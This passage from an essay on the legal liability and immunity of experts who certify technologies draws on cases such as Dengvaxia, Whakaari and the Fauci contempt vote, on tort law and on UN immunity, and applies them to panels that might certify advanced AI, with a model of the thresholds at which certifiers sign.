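In April 2016 the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, the first licensed vaccine against dengue, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. Its manufacturer, Sanofi, announced in November 2017 that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease. A second dengue infection is often more dangerous than a first, and the vaccine seems to act somewhat like a first infection in someone who has never been infected. More than 800,000 people had already received at least one dose. The government halted the programme within days of the announcement.

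The country's Public Attorney's Office blamed the vaccine for the deaths of many children and filed criminal complaints. In 2019 the Department of Justice found grounds to charge Janette Garin, the health secretary who had launched the programme, with reckless imprudence resulting in homicide. It also named other health officials, Sanofi employees, drug regulator officials, and researchers at a state institute that had helped test the vaccine. The regulator's officials came closest to being certifiers in the sense used here, because their agency had approved the vaccine for sale.

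It was hard for prosecutors to show that the officials had been careless in 2016, when some Filipino doctors were already warning about the risk but international experts generally supported using the vaccine in places with a lot of dengue. It was also hard to show that the vaccine had killed particular children. Dengue kills unvaccinated children too, and no vaccine protects everyone, so a vaccinated child who dies of dengue may have died despite the vaccine. An expert panel that reviewed 14 deaths could not establish that the vaccine had caused any of them. In 2025 the Department of Justice moved to drop the homicide cases, about six years after it had first recommended charges.

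The case shows how individuals can be blamed for a harm measured statistically. Sanofi's analysis found a higher risk across a group of children, but a homicide charge requires a named victim and a cause of death. At L'Aquila, relatives could at least describe to the courts a change of plan on a particular night. In the Sanofi case, doctors had no comparable way to tell whether a child would have survived without the injection.

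### A fine for a scientific institute

New Zealand dealt with GNS Science, the government-owned institute that monitors the country's volcanoes, as an organisation. GNS raised the alert level for the Whakaari (White Island) volcano from 1 to 2, the highest level short of an eruption, three weeks before it erupted on 9 December 2019. Tour companies kept taking visitors to the crater, and the eruption killed 22 people.

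The workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe, charged 13 organisations and individuals, including GNS. None of the GNS scientists faced a charge personally. GNS had hired helicopter pilots to fly its staff to the island, and it pleaded guilty to not doing enough to consult them and share information about the risk. In March 2024 a judge fined it 54,000 New Zealand dollars, which was small compared with the penalties for the tour companies.

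The court therefore punished GNS for failing in an ordinary duty towards people who worked for it, and the accuracy of the alert level played no part in the conviction. GNS had published an assessment and left the decision about visits to others. An AI institute could get into similar trouble over how it treats contractors who test a dangerous system, even if nobody questioned its scientific conclusions.

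### The Senate's pursuit of Anthony Fauci

Politicians can seriously harm an expert without proving that a judgment was wrong. Anthony Fauci directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases for nearly forty years and was a leading adviser during the COVID-19 pandemic. He did not certify a technology, and elected officials decided on lockdowns and school policy. On 29 July 2026 he appeared before the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, whose Republican chairman, Rand Paul, had publicly called for him to go to prison. Fauci made an opening statement and then declined to answer more than 100 times, citing his right under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution not to incriminate himself.

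On 6 August the committee voted along party lines to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress, an offence that carries up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress* (Greene, 2026) gives the vote as 8–7, while *Dr. Fauci, Senator Paul, and the Congressional Contempt Process* (Point of Order, 2026) gives it as 8–5. The resolution directs the vice president, as President of the Senate, to certify the committee's report to the federal prosecutor for Washington. A contempt resolution normally goes to the full Senate first, where this one would have needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Paul said he would bypass that vote and take the resolution straight to the Justice Department.

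The shortcut may have invalidated the referral. Lawfare argues that the contempt statute appears to require consideration by the full Senate. Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that administration officials doubted that the procedure was sound enough to support an indictment. At that point, in late August, the Justice Department had a letter from Paul but no formal referral, and the president had not decided whether he wanted the department to act.

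President Biden pardoned Fauci before any charge was brought. The pardon covers federal offences from 1 January 2014 to 19 January 2025 and has no effect on state prosecutions. OPB's *Senate Homeland Security committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress* (2026) notes that it does not protect him for later conduct, including testimony to Congress. Paul argued that a pardoned witness had nothing left to fear and so had no right to remain silent. Barbara McQuade, a former federal prosecutor, disagreed because prosecutors could still use new testimony to accuse Fauci of a crime that the pardon did not cover. Jonathan David Shaub, a law professor whom Greene also interviewed, said courts have hardly examined how a pardon affects the right to silence.

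Immunity for past advice removes the risk of prosecution for that advice, but it can also give investigators an argument for compelling the adviser to testify about it, and a mistake in that testimony could be a separate offence. A law that protected AI certifiers would need to address later inquiries as well as the original judgment.

Other investigations of Fauci have continued. Talking Points Memo's *The Ruthless Persecution of Anthony Fauci Is the Story of Our Time* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Louisiana and West Virginia subpoenaed him in August for records on grants, awards and book deals. In September the Senate committee tried to obtain immunity for one of his former assistants so it could compel her to testify. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Senate panel rejects effort to grant immunity to former Fauci aide* (2026), the motion won eight of the ten votes it needed.

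David Morens, Fauci's former senior adviser, pleaded guilty in August to conspiracy to defraud the United States (Etzel, *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy*, 2026). The indictment accused him of using private email to evade public records laws and of hiding or destroying records about research grants (Los Angeles Times, *Former Fauci adviser indicted for allegedly concealing communications related to COVID-19 research*, 2026). The charges did not concern a scientific judgment about safety. An adviser who gives honest but mistaken advice could avoid such charges by keeping proper records.

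The contempt vote had not led to an indictment of Fauci by 21 October, when Battiston and Sitia defended him in *Fauci in the jaws of a new inquisition* (2026). A Los Angeles Times column of 1 December, *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026), also mentions no charge. By then, the head of the National Institutes of Health had asked the journal *Nature* to investigate whether Fauci and others secretly helped to write a 2020 paper on the origin of the virus. Kristian Andersen, who co-wrote the paper, denied it.

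Battiston and Sitia expect that such treatment will discourage the best experts from joining advisory committees. This is plausible, but they offer no figures on refusals or resignations. They also accept that it is right to investigate the virus's origin and how officials handled the pandemic. A future adviser who receives a subpoena may not be able to tell whether it is part of a legitimate inquiry or a political vendetta.

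### Comparing those who faced penalties with those who did not

The table omits Fauci because the contempt case is about his refusal to answer questions. It lists Bernardo De Bernardinis, the civil protection official whom the Italian courts convicted, separately from the six scientists they cleared.

| Case | Paid by the certified party | Warning beforehand | Breach of a set procedure | Personal signature | Categorical statement | Outcome |
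|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L'Aquila, De Bernardinis | No | Tremors | No | No | Yes | Suspended prison sentence |
| L'Aquila, six scientists | No | Tremors | No | No | No | Cleared |
| Brumadinho, TÜV SÜD | Yes | Thin safety margin | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| PIP, TÜV Rheinland | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Company certificate | Yes | Liable in France, not in Germany |
| Pohang, five project members | No, but they ran the project | Magnitude 3.1 earthquake | In part | No | No | Acquitted, appeal pending |
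| Dengvaxia, officials and researchers | No | Some doctors' objections | Disputed | Regulator's approval | Yes, for the regulator | Prosecutors moved to drop charges |
| Whakaari, GNS Science | No | Its own raised alert | Yes, towards pilots | No | No | Fined |

Categorical statements of safety have the clearest link with penalties. De Bernardinis told viewers that there was no danger, whereas the scientists described a strong earthquake as improbable. They had all attended the same meeting and knew about the same tremors, so the comparison is close, but it is imperfect because informing the public was part of his job and not theirs. TÜV Rheinland also issued an unqualified certificate and faced legal proceedings over it in France. But the Dengvaxia charges failed even though the regulator had approved the vaccine, and GNS was fined although it had not declared anything safe.

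Almost every case in the table had an earlier warning, including those that ended in acquittal, so warnings do not distinguish the people convicted from those cleared. This is partly because investigators who look for warnings after a disaster usually find some. The court cleared the Pohang defendants even though they had felt an earthquake that their project had probably caused, which is a stronger warning than most certifiers receive.

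A breach of procedure seems to matter when the procedure has legal force. GNS pleaded guilty to breaching a statutory duty to people it had hired. The Pohang team had partly failed to follow its own safety rules, but the judges found no general standard by which to condemn it. Italy's Supreme Court used similar reasoning when it cleared the L'Aquila scientists. A detailed official procedure would therefore give AI certifiers a good defence if they followed it and make them easier to convict if they did not. Some experts might prefer no procedure, but they would then depend on judges being as lenient as those in the Pohang case.

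TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, the two certifiers paid by the companies they certified, face the largest claims relative to their role. Payment gives a claimant's lawyer an obvious motive to present to the court, as the Brumadinho messages do. But lawyers also prefer to sue defendants that can pay, and both certifiers are large businesses, from which claimants could recover much more than from an unpaid professor. These cases cannot show how much of the exposure comes from the conflict of interest and how much from the size of the company's assets.

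The evidence on personal signatures is even weaker. Brumadinho is the only case in which individual engineers signed a formal declaration, and their guilt is undecided. A signature makes it easier for prosecutors to find a defendant. At L'Aquila nobody had signed a safety declaration, and the prosecutors treated everyone at the meeting as jointly responsible.

The seven cases come from six countries, with different laws and kinds of penalty, and cannot support a statistical test. The paid certifiers were also the ones that issued formal certificates, so the effect of payment cannot be separated from that of formal certification. Nobody in the table has gone to prison under a final judgment for an honest scientific error about safety, though many spent years under investigation or on trial.

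### Certifications that never reach a court

These cases are well known because people died or were injured and someone looked for a culprit. They show what can happen to a certifier after a disaster, but give very little indication of how often certifying leads to trouble. To estimate that, a researcher would have to count every certificate of a given type, find those that preceded serious harm, and check how many of the certifiers faced a claim or a charge.

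As a hypothetical example, suppose 400 dams in Brazil each need two safety declarations a year, so auditors issue 8,000 in a decade. If two of those declarations are followed by fatal collapses and both lead to prosecutions, the chance of prosecution is one in 4,000 per declaration but 100% after a fatal collapse. An engineer who thinks only of Brumadinho will have the 100% figure in mind.

Even the figure for what happens after a disaster is probably too high in a collection like this one, because reporters cover trials more than investigations that find nobody at fault. But private settlements are hard to find, so some cases in which certifiers paid are missing. And harm that develops slowly, such as cancer from a building material, may appear after the certifier has retired or died.

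The low rate for dams should not reassure a panel on superintelligence much. Dam auditors issue thousands of similar certificates, and engineers know a good deal about why dams fail. A panel might certify superintelligence only once, with no record of earlier systems for estimating the odds.

The sample is also one-sided, because all the defendants in the table faced claims or charges over harm that had occurred, and none for refusing to approve something useful. Dengvaxia protected children who had already had dengue. When the Philippines stopped the programme, some of those children lost that benefit and a few may have died as a result, but no prosecutor has charged anyone over any such deaths.

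## Whom existing law can reach and whom it shields

An injured person who sues a certifier for negligence usually has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and loss to win damages. Suppose a panel certifies an AI system, a hospital uses it to run equipment, and a patient dies when the system fails. The patient's death is the loss, which is the easiest element to prove. The family would also have to show that the panel owed a duty of care to such patients, that a competent panel would have refused to certify the system, and that the patient would then have lived.

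Courts judge breach by comparing the certifier with a competent member of the same profession. That standard was the main difficulty in the PIP litigation, where the parties argued over how much a certifier had to check. English judges generally accept a practice that a responsible body of professionals follows, if it is logically defensible. AI evaluators have few settled practices, so each side would call experts on what a competent panel would have done, and those experts would probably disagree.

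Causation depends on whether the developer needed the certificate to release the system. If the panel only gave advice, it could argue that the developer would have released the system anyway. That argument fails if the law forbids release without the panel's approval. If only scientific consensus could lift a ban on building the system, the scientists would therefore be easier to sue than today's AI advisers.

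### When people who relied on a statement can sue

English courts once rarely compensated people who had lost money by relying on a careless statement. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, changed this in Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was about to place orders on credit for its client Easipower, and asked Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners, whether the client was creditworthy. Heller replied that Easipower was good for its ordinary business, though the sums were larger than usual. Easipower failed, and the agency lost more than £17,000. The judges said that someone with special skill who accepts responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The agency lost its case because Heller had given its answer "without responsibility".

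Caparo Industries v Dickman (1990) limited who can claim. Caparo took over a company after reading accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million, and alleged that a careful audit would have revealed a loss of more than £400,000. The House of Lords asked whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough, and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. It decided that the auditors owed Caparo no duty. Someone who makes a statement owes a duty only if they know that a particular person or limited group is likely to rely on it for a particular kind of transaction. The law required this audit so that shareholders could supervise the directors, but Caparo had used it to decide what to buy.

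An investor who bought shares in an AI company after reading a reassuring public report would be in Caparo's position, and the report's authors could add a disclaimer like Heller's. A certificate issued for particular customers to use, covering one system, is riskier for its author. In Smith v Eric S Bush (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and missed that a chimney lacked support. He had disclaimed responsibility to the buyer, but the House of Lords held him liable because he knew that she would probably rely on his report. A 1977 statute allows British courts to disregard such disclaimers by businesses if they are unreasonable, and prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

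Courts are more willing to find a duty of care when someone has been physically injured. In Perrett v Collins (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger hurt when it crashed. Three years earlier, the House of Lords had rejected a claim by cargo owners against a ship classification society, a body that inspects ships and certifies their condition. Its surveyor had let a damaged ship sail after temporary repairs, and the ship sank. The judges were reluctant to impose liability on a non-profit organisation that worked for the safety of everyone at sea. An unpaid AI panel would cite that decision in its defence, but a claimant who had been physically injured would rely on Perrett.

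American courts have sometimes made a distinction like the one between certifying and assessing. In 1969 a California court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's contents. That ruling did not concern the book's authors, so scientists who write a report can rely on it less than their publisher can. Even so, a seal on one product is a more promising basis for a claim than a book of general information.

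### Criminal negligence

In a criminal case, the state must prove negligence beyond reasonable doubt and can ask for a prison sentence. Countries differ on how serious the negligence must be. Under the Italian and German codes, causing a death by negligence is a crime, and the negligence generally need not be gross. In England, negligence that causes a death is manslaughter only if it is gross, meaning so bad that a jury considers it criminal.

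English manslaughter law can favour an expert who skipped a check. Honey Rose, an optometrist, failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly, and he died months later of a condition that a proper examination could have revealed. A jury convicted her of manslaughter, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2017. It held that the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have told her. An AI evaluator who skipped a test might therefore be less likely to be convicted of manslaughter than one who ran it and ignored an alarming result. Civil law has no such gap, because skipping a standard test is an ordinary breach of duty.

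Differences in prosecutors' discretion also help explain why some countries use criminal negligence more often. Italy's constitution obliges prosecutors to act when they have sufficient evidence of a crime, whereas English prosecutors can drop a case they think would not serve the public interest. Victims in Italy can also claim damages within the criminal trial, as they did at L'Aquila, which gives them a financial reason to want a prosecution.

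French law was closer to Italy's until 2000, when parliament raised the threshold for convicting people who cause harm only indirectly, after mayors complained about prosecutions over accidents. Prosecutors must now prove either a deliberate breach of a specific safety rule or a serious fault that exposed others to a grave danger the defendant could not have been unaware of. This reform probably protects certifiers more than most defendants, because they usually cause harm indirectly, through someone else's use of the technology.

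A panel member may be unable to escape blame by arguing that the other members would have certified the technology anyway. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in 1990, in a case about a leather spray that had made users ill. The company's managers had unanimously decided against a recall, and the court held that none of them could rely on the likelihood of being outvoted. It also accepted that the spray had caused the illnesses although nobody had identified the harmful ingredient. A court that followed this reasoning might convict the certifiers of an AI system even if researchers never worked out why it had failed.

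Some lawyers doubt that manslaughter is the right charge for bad scientific advice. Notaro (2014), in *Scientists and Earthquake Risk Prediction*, asks whether another offence would better fit experts who neglect their duty to assess a risk, because causation was so hard to prove in the L'Aquila case.

An offence of careless assessment could apply even if no one had died, so prosecutors would not need the kind of evidence the Italian courts relied on about victims' last evenings. It would also be one of the few criminal offences that could apply to a careless certification of superintelligence before any catastrophe. But it would expose certifiers to prosecution even when the technology turned out to be safe, and a worried expert might find that more frightening than the present law.

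### Two American rulings on government certification

Governments often certify technologies themselves, and they can limit lawsuits against themselves. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States over the negligence of its employees, but it exempts "discretionary" functions, even when officials abuse their discretion.

The Supreme Court applied this exemption in United States v. Varig Airlines (1984). A fire had started in a lavatory of a Varig Boeing 707 approaching Paris in 1973, and more than 120 people died, most from smoke and toxic gases. The airline and victims' families argued that US officials had negligently certified the 707's design, because the lavatory's waste bin could not contain a fire as the rules required. The certifying agency checked only a sample of manufacturers' work and left them to ensure that they complied with the rules.

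The Court unanimously rejected the claims. It held that Congress had left the agency to decide how thoroughly to inspect, and that choosing spot checks was a judgment about how to use limited staff. The protection extended to the employees who ran the checks, because they had to decide how far to trust each manufacturer. Allowing damages claims over such decisions would in effect let judges set aviation policy.

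Kevan Berkovitz, a baby, caught polio from an oral vaccine and was almost completely paralysed. In Berkovitz v. United States (1988), his family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the regulations required, and had later released a batch that did not meet safety standards. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claims proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

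Justice Thurgood Marshall set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether the official had a choice, since an official who must follow a specific rule has no discretion to protect. If so, the court asks whether the choice was the kind that involves social, economic or political policy. The test therefore shields policy decisions but not a failure to take a mandatory step.

The test also covers an official who follows every step but reaches the wrong answer. Marshall said that the outcome then depends on how the official was supposed to decide. A judgment that weighs policy is protected, but applying an objective scientific standard is not. For an AI regulator, checking whether a model scored below a fixed limit on a required test would probably be unprotected. Deciding that a 1% chance of disaster was acceptable would look much more like policy. American courts might therefore be least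 able to review the most consequential part of certifying superintelligence.

Legislators can shift this boundary through the wording of a statute. A statute that told an agency to certify AI systems it considered "adequately safe" would leave almost everything to the agency's discretion, while one that listed compulsory tests would let victims sue if officials skipped any of them. The Supreme Court strengthened the agencies' position in United States v. Gaubert (1991), when it said that if the rules give an official discretion, courts should presume the official's choices are based on policy. The claimant has to rebut that presumption, and whether the official actually thought about policy is irrelevant.

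### The immunity of UN experts

Section 22 of the United Nations' 1946 Convention on Privileges and Immunities protects "experts on missions", people who perform tasks for the organisation without being its officials. They are immune from "legal process of every kind", including lawsuits and prosecutions, for what they say, write or do in the course of the mission. This immunity continues after the mission ends. They are also immune from arrest while on mission, and governments may not seize their papers.

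The immunity belongs to the UN, and the Secretary-General has the power and the duty to waive it if it would obstruct justice and a waiver would not harm the organisation. The United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) require an expert to report any dispute about immunity to the Secretary-General, who "alone may decide" whether it exists and whether to waive it. The Secretary-General should inform the body that appointed the expert and may take its views into account. An expert who took a bribe to certify a technology could expect to lose immunity. The outcome for an honest but careless expert is harder to predict, particularly if many people had died and governments wanted someone held responsible.

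Two experts' disputes with their own governments led to rulings on the scope of Section 22. Romania prevented Dumitru Mazilu, who was writing a UN report on human rights and youth, from travelling to present his work, saying he was ill. The UN's Economic and Social Council asked the International Court of Justice whether the section applied to him, and in 1989 the court ruled unanimously that it did. It held that experts qualify even without a UN salary or travel abroad, and that they can rely on the immunity against their own country unless that country has made a valid reservation to the Convention. The Romanian government fell a week later, so its compliance was never tested.

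Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. Companies sued him for defamation after he criticised the Malaysian courts in a magazine interview. The Secretary-General found that he had spoken as part of his mission, but Malaysian judges let the first case continue. The International Court of Justice's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999) confirmed by fourteen votes to one that Section 22 applied. The opinion required national courts to settle immunity at the outset and to accept the Secretary-General's finding unless they had the most compelling reasons to reject it. It came more than two years after the first lawsuit, so even an expert with a strong claim to immunity can spend years in litigation.

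The UN General Assembly did not mention immunity when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) states that the 40 members serve "in their personal capacity" for three years. It also excludes employees of the UN system, so members do not receive the immunity that UN officials have. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the UN has designated each member an expert on mission, a status that carries its own immunity, and that each has promised not to take instructions from any government.

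It is less certain that this immunity would cover a declaration that superintelligence is safe. It protects only what members do in the course of their mission, which is to summarise existing research in reports that inform policy without prescribing it. The resolution limits that work to non-military AI, and the United Nations' *FAQ* adds that the panel is not a regulator and will not set rules or enforce standards. The Cumaraswamy opinion favours a broader reading, since it protected remarks that Cumaraswamy made to a magazine even though his mandate did not require them. But a Secretary-General who wanted to distance the UN from a disaster could argue that the members had gone beyond their task. The General Assembly could remove the doubt by giving the panel the job of certifying safety.

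The panel's disclaimers provide a little more protection. Its report represents a "broad consensus", no member has to endorse every point, and the UN does not adopt the findings as its own. A claimant would therefore struggle to show that a particular member made a particular statement. A formal, named vote to certify would remove this protection.

Immunity could leave victims with no court to go to. The Convention requires the UN to provide another way of settling private claims, but the UN has refused to use it in at least one major case. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. In 2013 the UN declined to consider the victims' claims because that would involve reviewing "political and policy matters", and American courts then upheld its immunity. The UN's argument resembles the one in Varig, but nobody outside the UN could test whether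 the peacekeepers had skipped a mandatory step.

### Writers, institute staff and auditors

Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report, and his legal position depends on which document he is working on. If he wrote a mistaken sentence for the panel, Section 22 would give him immunity. He would have no such immunity for the same sentence in the Safety Report, because governments started the process that produces it at a summit in Britain, without a treaty.

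More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes them as independent and as having "full discretion" over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). That independence makes the report more credible but makes it harder for a contributor to argue that a government is responsible for the text. The listed contributors come from universities, think tanks and public agencies, and at least one has no affiliation. An employer's insurance might cover some of them, if the employer counts work on the report as part of their job.

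The representatives governments nominate to the report's advisory panel have a smaller role. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) says they advise the chair on the content and promote the findings in their own countries. Some, such as Canada's chief science adviser, hold public posts and may have protection at home as state employees. Because the representatives only advise on the content, a claimant would struggle to prove that one representative's advice led to a particular sentence.

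The Safety Report currently exposes its writers to little risk of civil claims, because it gives policymakers general assessments, and Caparo makes a duty of care unlikely for statements of that kind. If governments asked the writers to declare a particular system safe, their reports would have a specific purpose and a known group of users. The writers could then face claims from people in many countries, each with its own negligence rules.

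Employees of a national AI institute have better protection against lawsuits than contractors do. A 1988 American statute bars negligence claims against individual federal employees over their official work and makes the United States the defendant instead. If the exemption for discretionary decisions also protects the government, the injured person has nobody left to sue. The statute does not cover contractors, so an outside tester could be sued for negligence over work done alongside federal staff who are immune.

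Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department. A claimant can sue the Crown for its employees' negligence, and would usually prefer that to suing the employee, who is also liable. English courts are reluctant to hold a public body liable merely because it failed to prevent harm by someone else, such as an AI developer. They are more willing to do so if the body accepted responsibility towards the claimant. The institute would therefore face more legal risk if it assured a hospital that a model was safe than if it tested the model and reported the results to ministers.

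Government employment offers much less protection from prosecution. Federal officers in the United States have some immunity from state charges when they act within their authority, but a British civil servant who causes a death through gross negligence can face the same charge as anyone else. A public post can even create the duty that prosecutors accuse an official of breaching, as it did in the L'Aquila case.

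A private auditor cannot rely on public status for protection. Its contract can limit the damages the developer can claim, but cannot bind an injured member of the public, and in Britain the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 would defeat a disclaimer of liability for negligently caused injury. Perrett v Collins is a particular warning to auditors because the inspector in that case had approved one identifiable machine for use. An auditor could reduce the risk by reporting test results and leaving the developer to declare the system safe, but customers and regulators who wanted a clear answer on safety would then have to get it from someone else.

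The table assumes that an honest but careless wrong clearance has killed people.

| Position | Criminal exposure | Civil exposure | Who pays | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the UN AI panel | Barred for acts within the mission, unless the Secretary-General waives immunity | Barred on the same terms | The UN, if it accepts the claim; possibly nobody | Statements outside the mandate; reputation; the member's main job |
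| Writer of the International AI Safety Report | Ordinary law of the country that prosecutes | Low for general assessments, higher for clearing a specific system | The writer, or an employer or insurer that agrees to cover the work | Liberty; savings if no cover exists; claims from abroad |
| Employee of a national AI institute | Mostly ordinary law, with partial immunity for US federal officers | Usually falls on the state; US law bars negligence claims against the individual | The state, unless an exemption defeats the claim | Liberty; career; political attack |
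| Private auditor | Ordinary law for individuals, and in some countries for the firm | Highest of the four, especially for physical injury | The firm and its insurer | Damages above the insurance limit; liberty; future business |

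## A model of the certifier's choice

Legal consequences are only part of what a certifier has at stake. Signing can also bring fees and credit, and refusing can bring blame for delay. A simple model compares the choice a certifier would make after weighing these consequences with the choice that would serve the public best. In the model, p is the probability that a technology will cause a disaster if it goes ahead, and the certifier estimates p honestly.

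### Two thresholds

Suppose society gains B if the technology goes ahead safely, loses L if it causes a disaster, and neither gains nor loses if the expert refuses to clear it. If the probability of disaster is p, clearing the technology brings an expected gain of (1 − p)B and an expected loss of pL. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss when p is below B/(B + L), so society should want the expert to clear the technology below that threshold and refuse it above.

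An expert who considers only personal consequences makes the same calculation with different payoffs. Let r be the expert's reward for a correct clearance, including any blame for delay avoided by signing, and let b be the expert's loss from a wrong one. This expert signs when p is below r/(r + b).

The numbers in this and later examples are illustrative. With r = 1 and b = 99, the expert's threshold is 1%. Legal protection that cut b to 9 would raise it to 10%. If L is 1,000 times B, society's threshold is about 0.1%. An expert without legal protection would sign at up to about ten times the risk that society should accept, and a protected expert at up to about a hundred times.

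Fear makes an expert too cautious only when b/r is greater than L/B. Take a medicine whose possible harm is four times its possible benefit. Society's threshold is then a 20% chance of harm, so an expert who won't certify above 1% will block many medicines that would leave patients better off, and protecting that expert helps patients. But if the loss from superintelligence really is 1,000 times the benefit, society's threshold is about 0.1%. The same expert's 1% threshold is then already too high, and protection would raise it further.

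Payment, like protection, raises the threshold. If a valuable client raises r to 10 while b stays at 99, the threshold rises to about 9%. The engineers who certified the dam at Brumadinho may have been in this position if, as the claimants say, they worried about losing Vale's business.

Few experts think only of themselves, however. Suppose an expert also cares about the public's gain B and loss L, which are 1 and 1,000 on the same scale as r and b. A correct clearance now brings the expert a gain of 2 and a wrong one a loss of 1,099, so the threshold is about 0.18%. Removing the personal loss would raise it only to 0.20%. Protection is therefore nearly harmless when experts care this much about the public. It is most dangerous when they don't care at all, and a government appointing a panel cannot easily tell how much its members care.

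### Disasters that leave nobody to assign blame

The cost b matters only if someone is left to impose it. If the expert can be blamed after only half of disasters, because the rest kill everyone or destroy the courts, the expected cost of a wrong clearance falls from 99 to 49.5 and the expert's threshold rises to about 2%. If the expert can be blamed after only one disaster in ten, the threshold is about 9%, almost as high as the legally protected expert's. Most people would count dying in the other nine as a cost, but the law adds nothing to it.

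Economists have long studied a milder form of this difficulty, called the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. Such a person treats the potential loss as $30,000, because a court cannot collect more. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and might spend too little on making it safe.

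The effect depends on the liability rule. Suppose a hypothetical auditor with $500,000 in assets could spend $40,000 on extra tests that would cut the chance of a $10 million accident from 10% to 5%. The tests would save society $500,000 on average. Under strict liability, where the auditor pays for any accident, they would save the auditor only 5% of $500,000, or $25,000, so a selfish auditor would skip them. Under a negligence rule, an auditor who ran the tests would owe nothing even if an accident followed. Running them would therefore save the auditor 10% of $500,000, or $50,000, which is more than the tests cost. Shavell proves more generally that people take proper care under negligence with fewer assets than they would need under strict liability. But the result assumes that everyone knows what proper care is, and the Pohang court found no established standard for that project.

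Shavell gives as one reason for criminal liability that the threat of prison can influence people who have no more money to lose. That threat does not work for extinction, because no one would be left to imprison. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate two situations that earlier writers had treated as one: a "judgment proof" injurer cannot pay, while a "disappearing defendant" avoids being caught. Extinction is more like the second, except that the claimants and judges disappear too, so making certifiers richer or better insured would not make liability a better deterrent.

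In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil starts from the same gap in liability. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He therefore proposes punitive damages, so that a developer whose system caused a smaller accident would pay both for that accident and for the catastrophe it had risked.

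If only half of disasters leave anyone to assign blame, doubling the penalty in those cases to 198 restores the expected penalty to 99 and the threshold to 1%. If only one disaster in a hundred does, the penalty would have to be 9,900, which few defendants could pay, so the judgment-proof problem returns. This is a reason to combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) outlines a framework by Weil that does this and requires more cover as an AI model's dangerous capabilities grow.

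Insurance improves safety only if insurers can see how careful their customers are. Shavell finds that full cover then leads to proper care, because careless customers pay higher premiums. Otherwise, full cover removes the reason to take care. An insurer could check whether a panel had run a given test, but would find it much harder to judge how carefully the panel had considered the result. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can keep people with few assets out of an activity. In certification, they would exclude independent academics and leave the work to large firms.

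Weil's proposal is aimed at developers' incentives and would work less well on certifiers. A developer can respond to higher damages by making its system safer, but a certifier can only test more or refuse to certify, and refusing is cheaper. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the article, Weil also agrees that companies might work to eliminate small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore set the highest punitive damages for accidents closely tied to catastrophe, so that preventing them also makes catastrophe less likely. Courts would have to judge how closely an accident is tied to a catastrophe that has never happened.

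### A panel of forty

The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members. If each member of a panel that size had a 0.9 probability of signing a certificate, and each decided independently, the chance that all 40 would sign is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. If 30 signatures were enough, the panel would certify more than 99.8% of the time. For a 50% chance of unanimity, each member would have to be about 98% likely to sign.

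Fear can also matter a great deal under the three-quarters rule. If it reduced each member's probability of signing from 0.9 to 0.7, the panel's chance of getting the thirty signatures needed for approval would fall from near certainty to about 31%.

Real experts do not decide independently, because they read the same papers and rely on the same tests. Suppose the shared evidence is reassuring 90% of the time and worrying otherwise, and each member signs with probability 0.99 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Each member's overall probability of signing is still 0.9, but the chance of unanimity is now about 60%, and the three-quarters rule succeeds about 90% of the time. Correlated judgment makes agreement much easier to reach but also less informative, since forty signatures based on one flawed test are little better than one.

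When blame is shared, the voting rule also affects how willing people are to sign. Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek (2014), in *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*, analyse a panel that votes on an innovation. If the panel rejects it, every member gets a payoff of zero. If the panel approves a good innovation, every member gains W. If it approves a bad one, every member loses C, and those who voted yes lose a further K, which represents personal blame.

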